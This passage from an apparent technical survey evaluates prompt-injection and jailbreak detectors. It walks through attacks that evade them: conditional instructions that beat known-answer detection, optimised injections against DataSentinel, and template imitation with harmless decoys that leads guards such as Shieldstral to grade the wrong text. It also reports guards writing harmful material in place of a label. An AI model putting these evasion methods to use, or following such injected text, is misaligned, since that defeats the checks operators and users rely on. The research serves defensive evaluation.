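Some prompted models are harder to sway. In *GuardrailAgent*, Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested a jailbreak detector built on GPT-4.1-mini, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. They appended five stock injection patterns to jailbreak prompts to try to make the detector answer "uncertain". They also put markers around each prompt to separate it from the detector's instructions.

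Without an injection, the detector caught 93.1% of the jailbreaks. A bare injected instruction left that figure unchanged. Adding escape characters or a request to ignore the context lowered it to 89.3%, and a fake completion, which makes the original task look finished, lowered it to 92.0%. A combination of these techniques lowered it the most, to 85.9%.

Chang and colleagues conclude that no pattern reliably forced an "uncertain" answer, but the combined pattern roughly doubled the share of missed jailbreaks, from 6.9% to 14.1%. They attribute the losses to the added text, which they say distorted the jailbreaks and made them look less like known attacks. That may be correct. However, earlier research also found the combined pattern most effective at making models follow injected instructions, so the ranking would be the same if the detector were obeying them. Testing an irrelevant suffix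 of equal length would have helped to decide between the two explanations.

GuardrailAgent's design makes it hard to apply the result to an ordinary judge. Before the model assesses a prompt's strategy, a search tool compares the prompt with about 2,400 known jailbreaks and flags close matches. This tool doesn't follow instructions in the prompt, so an attacker who fully controlled the model's verdict could still fail at this step. The remaining prompts go to a second tool, which compares them with summaries of 30 research papers on jailbreaks.

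The injection's goal also matters. A real attacker would ask for a benign verdict and revise the wording after each failure, whereas Chang and colleagues used fixed patterns from an existing benchmark. Their experiment is evidence that appending a well-known injection to a prompt may achieve little, at least when the detector has some protection around the model, but it is weaker evidence about an attacker who studies the detector first.

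### Guards that answer the request

A model that writes free text can also fail by doing what the screened prompt asks. Young (2025) tested ten guards on 1,445 prompts in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. Two sometimes wrote the harmful material instead of returning a label. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of its responses and IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. These replies included disinformation and scripts for manipulating people.

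Young suggests that both guards were reverting to their earlier training as general assistants. If so, fine-tuning had hidden their tendency to follow instructions without removing it. The attacker does not need to address the guard for this to happen, because the guard can answer a request meant for the target model before that model does.

The percentages are approximate because Young's software identified these failures by searching for long, conversational replies, and Young checked only a sample by hand. The software also cut off every reply at 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words, so it is hard to see how the replies could include the complete articles the paper describes.

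A poorly matched template could produce the same behaviour, so it matters which templates Young used. The method section mentions "model-specific system prompts", which could mean the developers' own templates or adaptations of them. A later experiment suggests they were the developers' own. Young ran five of the guards under seven templates, and each guard's accuracy with its native template was within one percentage point of its accuracy in the main test. The accuracy of Google's ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on the template, and its native template gave the result closest to the main test.

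Nemotron was among the five, so its failures probably occurred under its native template or something close to it. Changing the template didn't fix the wider problem, since 13% to 21% of Nemotron's replies in that experiment contained no readable verdict. The Granite model was not among the five, so a mismatched template could still explain its failures.

Young considers these failures worse than an ordinary miss because the guard writes new harmful text. In most applications, though, nobody sees what the guard writes, so the immediate danger is that the parser finds no label and lets the prompt through.

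The Granite figures show how much the parser's rule can matter. The guard blocked 49.9% of harmful prompts and allowed 12.5%. The remaining 37.6% presumably produced no readable verdict, and by the same reasoning, neither did 8.6% of benign prompts.

| Rule for a reply with no readable verdict | Harmful prompts passed | Benign prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the prompt | 50.1% | 25.7% |
| Block the prompt | 12.5% | 34.3% |

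An application should pass a text only if the guard's reply exactly matches an expected safe label. If the guard replies with anything else, the application should record the reply and either block the text or hold it for another check. It should never show that reply to a user or send it to another model, since the reply may contain the material the guard was supposed to stop.

Rerunning the same guard is a poor solution because random sampling gives the attacker another chance at a "safe" verdict. A different detector is a better fallback. So is the guard's own label-token score, unless the combined probability of the two labels is low. Where outsiders can edit shared documents, blocking lets anyone who can confuse the guard make the assistant refuse a legitimate document.

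### Using obedience as the alarm

Known-answer detection uses the prompted judge's weakness, its tendency to follow instructions in the text, as a signal. The detector's software asks a language model to repeat a secret key, a random string, while ignoring the text that follows, then appends the text to be screened. If the text is an ordinary web page, the model should return the key. If the page contains an injection, the model may follow the injection instead, and the software detects the attack because the key is missing.

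Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, found that this method made too many errors with an ordinary language model. Its FPR reached 10% on one task, and its FNR reached 21% on attacks that an algorithm had optimised. Their remedy was to make the detection model even more susceptible to injection. The reasoning is easier to follow in symbols. Call the detection model g, the target model f, the request for the key s, the key k and the application's own instruction t. The detector flags a text x if

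g(s + x) ≠ k

where the plus sign means joining two pieces of text. To succeed, an attacker needs a text that meets two conditions at once:

g(s + x) = k and f(t + x) = the attacker's chosen output

Liu and colleagues expected these conditions to conflict, because a text forceful enough to divert f should also divert g, especially if g has been trained to be easier to divert. They trained g by alternating between two steps. In one, an algorithm optimised injections to meet both conditions against the current version of g. In the other, they updated g so that it would not return the key on those injections but would return it on clean texts.

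On nine existing attacks, DataSentinel had an FPR close to zero and an FNR of at most 7%. It also detected three adaptive attacks well when the attacker's task differed from the application's. It was less effective when the two tasks were the same. For example, an attacker who wants a spam filter to misclassify one message may not need to insert any instruction into the text.

DataSentinel's signal can fail even when the attacker does not adapt to it. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) found that the released detector flagged only 38.3% of requests designed to make a model reveal its hidden instructions. Many such requests contain no obvious attempt to hijack the model. Liu and colleagues did not build DataSentinel to detect these requests, but an operator might easily assume that it does.

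Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, then attacked DataSentinel on the task it was built for. They used two applications, a sentiment classifier and a spam detector, and tried to make each perform the other's task. Their attacker was a language model that had the defence's method section in its prompt. It proposed a text, received a score, and tried again, while reinforcement learning updated its weights to favour texts that scored well. A text earned a higher score for making the target model perform the wrong task and for making the detection model return the correct key.

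The attacker's early attempts were simple and failed. After some training, the attacker found a few partial successes and quickly refined them. The text in the published example redefined the model's assignment rather than telling the model to abandon it. It presented spam detection as the main task and kept sentiment as one consideration in the decision. Attacks bypassed DataSentinel in every case that Nasr and colleagues tried, and the target model performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

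The score used the secret key, which a real attacker wouldn't have. However, Liu and colleagues assumed an attacker with full access to the detection model and the wording of its instruction, who could invent a key, optimise a text against it and hope that the text also works with the defender's key. The use of the secret key would matter more if the successful text had to contain it, but the published example does not. A more serious limit is that Nasr and colleagues tested only one pair of tasks.

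Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, had already defeated known-answer detection without optimisation or access to the model's internals. They wrote an instruction that tells the model to return the key if the prompt asks for one, and otherwise to carry out the attacker's task. This satisfies both of the attacker's conditions, because g receives the request for the key and f does not. In the most successful cases, detection fell to 1.5% and the target model carried out the attack up to 88% of the time.

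A conditional instruction can also defeat MELON, which runs an agent a second time with a harmless dummy request and raises an alarm if the agent repeats a tool call. Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without information about how the defense worked. When given MELON's paper and code, the search found a conditional instruction and succeeded 95% of the time.

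DataSentinel's developers trained it to follow injected instructions, so its failure doesn't predict how a guard trained to resist them would perform. The attack still clearly shows that an instruction aimed at a detector can work. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the training made the detector more vulnerable, because a model that readily follows injected text will also follow an injected condition. Keeping the key secret doesn't help, because the defender's request and the attacker's text share one prompt. The attacker only has to refer to the key, and the detection model can copy it from the request.

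## Can text imitate the detector's own prompt?

Generative guards and prompted judges have the same weakness as known-answer detection, because the developer's words and the attacker's text are in the same prompt. Target rebinding exploits this without giving the detector an order. The attacker supplies a harmless text alongside the harmful request. If the detector grades only the harmless text, it correctly judges that text safe, and the application passes the whole input to the target model, including the harmful request.

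Utkarsh Kanwat, an independent researcher, measured the attack in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*. Kanwat used harmful requests from public benchmarks to test guards that check for harmful content rather than prompt injection. A guard with the same template and a question about injections would probably behave the same way, but Kanwat did not test one.

### One stream of tokens

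A template separates the developer's words from the screened text only by convention. In Shieldstral's template, plain-text labels mark the instruction, the question and the document, and the developer pastes the screened text after the last label. That text can contain the same labels. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) describes the same problem in applications that build prompts from templates, where the model receives "one flat token stream" and has to infer which parts carry the developer's authority.

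Shieldstral's flexibility may make it more vulnerable to this kind of imitation. According to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), policies "live entirely in the prompt", so one model can serve many policies without retraining. But because the model learns its task from the prompt, it has no fixed task to rely on when the text it is checking makes the prompt seem to contain two tasks.

Software for chat models partly prevents this imitation by marking the start and sender of each message with special tokens, vocabulary entries that the text of a message should never be able to produce. However, *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) points out that text resembling these boundaries can still fool a model. *ChatInject* (2025) reports that, in tests on agents, imitated chat templates helped attacks more on models with explicit role markers, such as Qwen-3, than on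 Grok-2, whose template has little more than a separator. Clear markers may help the attacker because a model that has learned to rely on them will also rely on a good copy.

### What it takes to fool Shieldstral

Kanwat took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection, and kept the 75 that Shieldstral scored above 0.9. Kanwat then added different pieces of text after each request and counted how many requests the guard let through at a threshold of 0.5. Kanwat fixed the procedure and wrote down predictions before running the experiment.

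| Text added after the request | Flagged requests that Shieldstral then passed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| An order to disregard the text above | 0% |
| Irrelevant filler of similar length | 0% |
| Imitated instruction and question, no document | 0% |
| Imitated document only | 9% |
| Imitated question and document | 100% |
| Imitated instruction, question and document | 92% |

With only 75 requests, a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. Even so, the full imitation was far more effective. The imitated question and document lowered the median score from 0.986 to 0.016, and a much stricter threshold of 0.1 would still have let through 84% of the requests.

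In the last row of the table, the imitated instruction field contained the same order to disregard the text above. If Shieldstral had been following orders, adding one should have made the attack stronger, but the success rate fell slightly.

Attackers don't need to copy the template exactly. Kanwat tried seven styles of label, and they got between 83% and 100% of requests through, while the same words without labels got none through. Keeping the developer's question secret doesn't help much. A generic safety question worked on 89% of requests, and five wrong guesses stacked together worked on every request. The position of the imitation mattered more, and the success rate fell to 15% when it came before the request instead of after it.

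Some obvious countermeasures had little effect. A policy warning about instructions inside the document changed nothing, which makes sense because the attack contains no instruction to ignore. The attack still succeeded 88% of the time with the label brackets escaped, 91% with labels stripped out, and 93% with the document fenced off by a random marker.

### Grading the wrong text or being persuaded

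Kanwat varied the decoy, the harmless text that the attacker offers for grading, to test whether the added lines persuaded Shieldstral to call the request safe or led it to grade the decoy instead. The decoy's content should matter much only in the second case, where a harmful decoy should get a harmful verdict. On 39 flagged requests, Shieldstral passed every one that came with a harmless decoy and none that came with a decoy it would have flagged on its own.

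This comparison is evidence against persuasion, but it doesn't rule out dilution. A harmful decoy adds harmful text, so a guard that reacted to the overall mix would flag it too. In the table's controls, irrelevant filler got nothing through and a harmless document without a question got 9% through, so at least for Shieldstral, the harmless words alone were not diluting the signal.

A larger test used 40 decoys of varying harmfulness on 150 requests. Decoys that scored below 0.1 on their own got 98% of the requests through, and decoys that scored above 0.9 got none through. Results for decoys with scores between these were less consistent. In the smaller test, one decoy with a score of 0.03 got a third of the requests through, and the median score of those attacked texts was 0.71. The request evidently still influenced the score, so Shieldstral doesn't simply score the decoy instead of the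 request.

The attack seems to need a complete new task with something harmless to grade. When the imitation changed only the question, for example to ask whether the text was a poem, and then repeated the harmful request as the document, at most 9% got through. With false records of an earlier safety approval, 6% to 19% got through, compared with 96% for the question and decoy on the same items.

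The evidence for this explanation is behavioural. Kanwat also looked for the mechanism inside the network by copying internal states from one input to another, but replacing the states at the imitated labels barely changed the verdict. Kanwat considers that experiment uninformative about rebinding.

### Five guards

Kanwat then built a benchmark, GuardRebind, with 52 families of attack that vary in features such as label style, position and number of imitated tasks. For each guard, the table counts only the harmful items that it flagged before the attack. The "own template" column shows the result of imitating the guard's whole grading task, an attack that Kanwat chose before the final tests. The best family is the strongest of the 52, chosen after those tests, so its result slightly overstates how well an attacker would do.

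| Guard | Harmful items flagged before attack | Best family | Own template imitated | Instructions only | Imitation with harmful decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral 3B | 300 of 600 | 99.2% | 71.7% | 7.0% | 13.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 374 of 600 | 100% | 100% | 2.9% | 11.1% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 168 of 600 | 100% | 73.6% | 20.2% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 536 of 600 | 93.4% | 81.7% | 0.7% | 0% |
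| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 113 of 200 | 100% | 71.7% | 6.2% | 9.4% |

Every guard failed badly, but rebinding does not explain every failure, and ShieldGemma is the clearest exception. A full imitation got 83.3% of the items ShieldGemma had flagged past it when the decoy was harmless, and 84.3% when the decoy was harmful. If ShieldGemma had been grading the decoy, it would have flagged the harmful one, so the added structure must be lowering the score in some other way. ShieldGemma had also missed 72% of harmful items before any attack, so its 100% figure applies only to the 28% it caught.

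On Llama Guard 3, a control that added harmless text with no labels after the request got 41.2% of flagged items through. The same kind of control got only 4.3% through on Shieldstral. Measuring the imitation on Llama Guard 3 without this control would greatly overstate its effect, although the best imitations still added up to 59 percentage points. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard also both have templates that instruct the model to assess only the last user turn, so a guard that grades an imitated last turn is, in a sense, following its template.

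Qwen3Guard was the hardest to fool with simple attacks. Generic labels never got more than 18.3% of items through. In a small trial, imitating only the conversation worked on 5 of 40 items, while imitating the entire task, including the policy and the list of categories, worked on all 40. Length doesn't explain the difference, because harmless filler as long as the full imitation got only 4.7% of items through in the main benchmark.

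The result for gpt-oss-safeguard is more surprising because its design looks like a good defence. Special tokens separate the system message, which contains the developer's policy, from the screened text, and OpenAI trained the model to give system messages priority. Generic imitations succeeded only 2% to 13% of the time, but a plain-text imitation of new developer and user turns succeeded 71.7% of the time. In a separate run on 30 requests, a similar structure worked on 93% of them when the decoy was harmless and on none when it was harmful, much like the result on Shieldstral.

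An attack's success also depends on how the application reads the guard's reply. When an attacker stacked several imitated tasks, gpt-oss-safeguard sometimes returned a verdict for each. Reading only the last verdict, instead of flagging the item if any verdict was unfavourable, would have raised the success rate of two attack families from about 3% to about 90%.

### Resistance to orders without a head

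None of these five guards uses a separate classification head for its verdict, but attacks that only gave instructions got at most 7.0% of flagged items past four of them and 20.2% past ShieldGemma. In Biswas's test, one instruction addressed to the prompted Qwen judge made it miss about half of the attacks it had been catching. The figures aren't strictly comparable because the attacks and texts differed, but they suggest that fine-tuning may provide much of the resistance that people credit to the head.

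Mistral built the final Shieldstral model by merging two fine-tuned checkpoints with the original instruction-following model, and presents the retained ability to follow instructions as an advantage. The guard can therefore follow a developer's instructions and still ignore a direct command inside the document.

This resistance has limits. The instruction-only attacks were few, and nobody optimised them against a particular guard. In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect from a sentence that gives no instruction. When they added a statement that a phishing email was a training example and not a real attack, the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 missed 62% of the phishing emails it had previously flagged. This was about 32 emails, since it had flagged only about half of the phishing emails without the statement. Fine-tuning may teach a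 guard to ignore commands without teaching it to reject false descriptions.

The same kind of statement had the opposite effect on Prompt Guard 2, the head detector, raising the share of injections it flagged from 66% to 100%. Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained on injections treats a sentence about its input as a sign of attack. This result favours Prompt Guard 2, but probably because of what it learned to recognise rather than because it uses a classification head. Llama Guard 3 was also judging a different kind of text, which limits the comparison.

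### Which designs have something to imitate

Neither Kanwat nor Li and colleagues tested an imitated template against a detector with a classification head, so the argument about heads is based on inference.

A classification head on a decoder that keeps its template is probably vulnerable to this attack, because it reads the same last-token hidden state that the output layer uses to produce a label-token score. Kanwat tried to trace the mechanism using pairs of inputs in which the request and the decoy had swapped places. This didn't explain the attack, but copying the last token's state from one input to the other, at any of the last six of the network's 26 layers, flipped the verdict at least 99% of the time. The state already contains the mistaken verdict before the output layer reads it, so a head that had learned from ordinary examples to read the same state would most likely make the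 same mistake.

The borderline decoys showed that the request still affects the score. A head trained on imitation attacks might learn to use that effect, but so might a guard that outputs "yes" or "no".

Two experiments on other kinds of systems suggest that returning only a score does not by itself protect a model from manipulation. *Illusions of Relevance* (2025) mentions earlier work on rerankers, which are models that score how well a passage answers a search query. Some rerankers wrap the passage in a template with label words, and researchers manipulated their scores by inserting related words into the passage.

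The other experiment tested Jev, a commercial judge from TypeSafe AI that writes no text and returns only a probability for each answer the developer has defined. Li and colleagues added false records of earlier safety checks to its structured input. On general content moderation, none of eight such forgeries got anything past Jev. On phishing, one of them got 24% of the flagged emails through, and a combination of two got 29% through. The same combination got 33% of flagged emails past GPT-6 Astra, a prompted judge. Li and colleagues think the results differed between tasks because phishing has no single clear cue, so a judge must weigh many signals together. The forgeries were not target rebinding, since they supplied a false verdict rather than a new document to grade, but they show that added structure can mislead a detector that can only return fixed answers.

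A content-only encoder such as Prompt Guard 2 should be immune to rebinding, because it has no template to imitate. Text that imitates a system message might even raise the encoder's score, since it looks like an injection. A decoder fine-tuned on one fixed question, with the bare text as its only input, should be immune too, whether its score comes from a classification head or from two vocabulary words. However, the developer would have to retrain the decoder to change the policy.

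Leaving out the template would not stop other kinds of added text from lowering a detector's score. The harmless text that got 41.2% of items past Llama Guard 3 did not imitate the detector's prompt, and an encoder could have a similar weakness.

### Repairing a guard that keeps its template

Developers who need an adjustable policy have to protect the template instead. The simplest approach is to search the screened text for anything that looks like a label and block it. Kanwat tried this with a fixed list of patterns, which stopped every attack the list anticipated but missed 23.2% of a set of unfamiliar attacks. All the missed attacks used labels in Spanish or Chinese. The filter also flagged more than half of a set of harmless forms, FAQs and chat logs, because these contain labels too.

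A more careful repair marks the start and end of the document with boundary tokens, two reserved vocabulary entries that screened text can't produce. The software tokenizes the document separately, with special-token handling switched off, and then adds the boundary tokens. Developers need to check that text can't produce the tokens they choose. With special-token handling off, ordinary text could still produce 12 of Qwen3Guard's 26 added tokens and 242 of ShieldGemma's 249.

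Boundary tokens alone did not help Shieldstral, which had never learned what the tokens meant. On attacks with unfamiliar structures, decoys and questions, the success rate was 75.0% without them and 76.8% with them.

What did work was further training. Kanwat kept a frozen copy of the original guard, used it to score each part of an attacked text separately, and trained the guard to give the whole text the highest of those scores:

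target(c) = max(f₀(c), f₀(s₁), f₀(s₂), …)

Here c is the whole text, s₁ and s₂ are its parts, and f₀ is the score from the frozen copy. In one of Kanwat's examples, a request scored 0.999 alone and 0.023 with the imitation attached. The decoy was harmless, so the target for the whole text was 0.999. Including f₀(c) keeps the target high for texts whose parts are harmless separately but harmful together, provided the original guard could recognise them.

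Taking the maximum also helps the detector catch harmful text placed after the imitation. Kanwat trained another version to return the score of the original text alone, whatever came after it. That version resisted ordinary rebinding nearly as well, but it had learned to disregard everything after the imitation. An attacker could begin with innocent text, add the imitation and put the harmful text last. That version flagged only 0.8% of such texts, while the version trained on the maximum flagged all of them.

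After training on the maximum, two runs of Shieldstral let through 0.8% and 1.6% of the unfamiliar attacks, down from 75.0%. Adding boundary tokens did not clearly improve on this, at 0.9%. Each run took about 17 minutes on one consumer graphics card. Ordinary detection barely changed, with AUROC falling from 0.81 to 0.80, although the sample was too small to rule out a larger drop. In an easier test, the same training on Llama Guard 3 cut the attack success rate from 82.0% to 2.5%. It also made the model flag 22.5% of harmless texts that contained a harmless imitation, up from 2.4%, and Kanwat doesn't know why.

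### Searching for a way past the repair

All the attacks in that evaluation came after the request, and none were adapted to the guard. Kanwat therefore gave an attacker access to the trained guard's score and up to 300 tries per item. The attacker changed one or two features at a time, such as the label style, the position or the decoy, and kept the changes that lowered the score. This got 47 of 50 flagged items past the trained guard, and 34 of 50 when the guard also had boundary tokens. This was the only test in which the tokens clearly helped, and it used only one trained model of each kind.

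In 34 of the 47 successes, the search had moved the imitation in front of the request. Only 162 of the 10,000 attacked training examples had that arrangement, so the attacker had found a gap in the training data. Trying all 654 attack forms in the benchmark's grammar, without using the score as a guide, got only 4 of the 50 items past the detector. More training examples with the imitation in front might close this particular gap, but Kanwat didn't test that.

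Hiding the score from users may not help much. Li and colleagues ran a shorter search, with at most eight tries per request, against Jev and GPT-6 Astra. The search succeeded on 5 of 50 requests against Jev and 11 of 50 against Astra when it used the probabilities, and on 4 and 14 when it had only the final decision.

Kanwat also repeated the search with only harmless user prompts placed around the request, without labels or an imitated question. This was enough for 26 of the 47 items that the full search had got past the trained guard. An attacker could run this same search against a detector that has no template.

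## What does the detector miss when nothing addresses it?

Detectors of every design miss some attacks that don't address them. Suppose the hidden line in the supplier's page asks the assistant to write its answer in emoji. The line doesn't give the detector an order or imitate a template, but it still gets through if the detector never learned to recognise lines of that kind.

A developer's own test results often hide the attacks a detector misses, because the test attacks come from the same collections as the training attacks. In a more informative test, the tester sets the threshold on one set of benign texts, for example so that the detector flags 1% of them. The tester then keeps that threshold while scoring attacks and benign texts from sources not used to set it. For each new source, the tester should report the FNR and FPR, which show the error rates an operator would see at that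 threshold, and the AUROC, which shows whether a different threshold could have done better.

### One threshold, several kinds of text

Biswas ran this test on three encoders with classification heads and on the prompted Qwen judge, and set the thresholds using 399 ordinary, benign prompts. The attacks inside documents were emails and tables from BIPIA, a Microsoft collection, that were also used in the test with the added sentence. The table below separates the instructions that insert scams or misinformation from the benign-looking ones, which only change the form of the output. A last set contained only harmless prompts with words that are common in injections.

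| | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | ProtectAI v2 | Qwen2.5-7B judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks missed | 1.0% | 8.3% | 13.6% | 8.1% |
| Direct injections missed | 53.2% | 83.7% | 54.8% | 31.2% |
| Scams and misinformation in documents missed | 21.7% | 90.0% | 65.0% | 46.7% |
| Benign-looking instructions in documents missed | 69.3% | 96.7% | 69.3% | 80.5% |
| Clean documents flagged | 14.5% | 2.7% | 39.7% | 0.1% |
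| Harmless prompts with trigger words flagged | 19.2% | 13.0% | 46.0% | 2.9% |
| AUROC, benign-looking instructions | 0.625 | 0.585 | 0.424 | 0.909 |

All four detectors caught most jailbreaks and did worst on the benign-looking instructions. The judge missed more of those instructions than two of the three encoders did, but miss rates don't account for how often each detector flagged clean documents. ProtectAI's detector flagged 31% of the attacks and 40% of the clean documents, so an operator would have done better by flagging documents at random. Its AUROC is below 0.5 because a clean document usually scored higher than an attack.

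The judge's AUROC of 0.909 means it usually scored an attack above a clean document. It missed 80.5% of the attacks because nearly all its scores for documents, clean or not, fell below a threshold chosen on ordinary prompts.

### A misplaced threshold or scores that overlap

A detector can miss attacks because its threshold is set too high or because its scores don't separate attacks from clean pages. Suppose three attacks score 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, and three clean pages score 0.003, 0.002 and 0.001. A threshold of 0.5 misses every attack, but a threshold of 0.005 catches all three without a false alarm, so the operator only has to lower the threshold. If the scores of attacks and clean pages were scattered over the same range, no threshold would help, and the developer would have to retrain or replace the detector.

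Biswas checked which fault the encoders had by choosing a new threshold for each so that it flagged 1% of the clean documents. An operator could do the same, since it requires only clean documents. The encoders then missed 96% to 100% of the benign-looking instructions. The larger Prompt Guard 2's miss rate on scams and misinformation also rose, from 21.7% to 68.3%. It had caught many of those attacks only because its earlier threshold was low enough to flag one clean document in seven.

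Biswas did not re-tune the judge, so its detection rate at the encoders' 1% FPR is unknown. The AUROC doesn't give that rate, because it averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would accept. But the judge caught 19.5% of the attacks at only a 0.1% FPR, and lowering its threshold could only raise the share of attacks caught. The encoders caught at most 4% at a 1% FPR. So on these attacks the prompted judge was clearly the better detector, even though a single added sentence could sway it.

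The attacks that the encoders missed had mean scores of roughly 0.001 to 0.007, so an operator who sent only borderline texts to a human reviewer would not have caught them. When Biswas ran the documents through Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the target, 44% of the attacks that the larger Prompt Guard 2 had missed succeeded, compared with 37% of those it had caught. That difference is within the margin of error, but there is no sign that the missed attacks were weaker.

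All of this rests on one collection of short documents, with the instruction always at the end.

### Wording and surroundings

To find out why the encoders missed these attacks, Biswas separately varied whether an instruction was worded harmfully and whether it stood alone or inside a document. The figures below are mean scores.

| Instruction | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | ProtectAI v2 |
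|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful wording, alone | 0.105 | 0.056 | 0.226 |
| Harmful wording, in a document | 0.072 | 0.012 | 0.086 |
| Benign wording, alone | 0.001 | 0.049 | 0.523 |
| Benign wording, in a document | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.070 |

The larger Prompt Guard 2 responded mainly to harmful wording and scored the benign instructions near zero, whether they stood alone or were in a document. ProtectAI's detector scored the benign instructions higher than the harmful ones when they stood alone, but its score for the benign instructions fell to about a seventh when they were in a document.

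To test whether a document dilutes the signal simply by adding length, Biswas surrounded the same benign instructions with up to 600 characters of either a coherent document or neutral padding. At full length, ProtectAI's detector gave the instructions a mean score of 0.007 in the document and 0.600 in the padding. Length therefore doesn't explain the drop, which probably comes from the ordinary, coherent text around the instruction. Biswas labels these experiments exploratory because they were not part of the original plan.

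Some of the low scores here are not mistakes. A detector should pass a request for an answer in emoji when a user types it, but the same words at the end of a supplier's page are an injection, because the supplier has no business instructing the assistant. Prompt Guard 2 can't tell these cases apart because it receives only the text, not its source. Its lack of a template protects it from target rebinding but also deprives it of that information. Meta's definition of "malicious" also requires an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions, and a polite request for emoji makes none. Part of the 69% miss rate therefore reflects what Meta built the detector to find. Even so, these misses leave an operator's assistant open to answering in emoji or following more damaging instructions in equally bland words.

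The same reliance on wording causes false alarms. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors on 113 harmless prompts, each containing three words typical of attacks, and then removed those words.

| Detector | Ordinary safe prompts flagged | Harmless prompts with trigger words flagged | Same prompts without the words flagged |
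|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

The last two columns can be compared directly because they come from the same prompts. Removing the trigger words more than halved the false alarms of ProtectAI's detector and almost eliminated those of Prompt Guard 2. It made much less difference to Lakera Guard, which still flagged nearly half of the prompts, so something else about them must also have set it off.

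### Leaving one dataset out

A detector can also learn to recognise which dataset a text came from. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this inflates test results. Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, assembled 18 datasets with about 105,000 texts and trained linear probes on the hidden states of four language models. Each probe is a single-layer classification head on a frozen decoder.

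The usual test, cross-validation, splits the pooled texts at random into training and test portions, so every dataset appears in both. Fomin compared this with leave-one-dataset-out testing, which trains the probe on all the datasets but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. With Llama-3.1-8B as the backbone, the probe's AUROC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 on held-out datasets. Across the four models, the AUROC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

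The makeup of the collection makes the drop plausible. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only benign texts, including a corpus of emails from the energy company Enron. A probe that learns to recognise Enron emails gets all of them right in cross-validation without learning anything about attacks. The datasets are also very easy to tell apart: a classifier trained to identify a text's source from its internal features was right 96.6% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing.

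Fomin then looked for individual features that depended on particular datasets. A tool called a sparse autoencoder splits a hidden state into many features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. For each feature j, Fomin computed a retention score:

r_j = the smallest value, over all left-out datasets i, of (weight of j without dataset i) / (weight of j with all datasets)

If a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe and 0.1 when a certain dataset is left out, its retention is 0.05, and nearly all its apparent value came from that dataset. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 14 were shortcuts on Llama and 22 on Google's Gemma. A stricter cutoff would lower Llama's share from 28% to 14%, and a looser one would raise it to 56%.

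Removing all 14 shortcuts from the Llama probe changed the AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the drop. Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the datasets and training the probe to ignore the source of a text. The best improved accuracy on unfamiliar datasets by 0.7 points, and the worst reduced it by 1.75.

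A detector's average score across datasets can be a poor guide to its score on any one of them. InjecAgent is a dataset of attacks injected into the results of an agent's tools. The probe on Llama detected 98.9% of these attacks without having trained on the dataset, while the same kind of probe on a small Qwen model, trained on the same data as the Llama probe, detected none. The heads were identical, so the difference came from the backbone.

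### Released detectors on indirect attacks

Fomin also tested released detectors on indirect attacks, which hide instructions in emails, code and tables. The last column of the table shows how the Llama probe did on attacks from datasets it had not trained on, with its threshold set to match the FPR of that row's detector.

| Detector | Indirect attacks flagged | Benign texts flagged | Indirect attacks flagged by the probe at the same FPR |
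|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 37.3% | 0.4% | 20.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 27.4% | 3.0% | 60.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B judge | 7.1% | 4.4% | 64.9% |

Prompt Guard 2 did better than the probe at Prompt Guard 2's very low FPR, the range that matters to an operator with mostly innocent traffic. The probe's large leads over the other two detectors came at FPRs seven to eleven times as high. Llama Guard 3 was also working outside its purpose, which is to detect harmful content. It flagged 97.4% of plainly harmful requests, while Prompt Guard 2 flagged 36.7%.

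Attacks through an agent's tools formed a separate category. Prompt Guard 2 and Llama Guard could not be tested on them because their input formats have no place for tool descriptions. The judge flagged only 21.5% of these attacks.

The judge's 7.1% is due more to its prompt than to a weakness of judges in general. Fomin tried four prompts with the same model on a smaller selection of texts. With the basic prompt, the judge found 11% of indirect injections with an FPR of 1.4%. Adding three worked examples raised this to 46%, with an FPR of 3.5%. Telling the model to act as a security analyst raised it to 93%, but the judge then flagged 91% of the harmless emails in BIPIA. Because Fomin's judge wrote its label as text, each prompt gave a single fixed trade-off between detection and false positives. Reading the label-token score, as Biswas did, would have given the operator a threshold to adjust.

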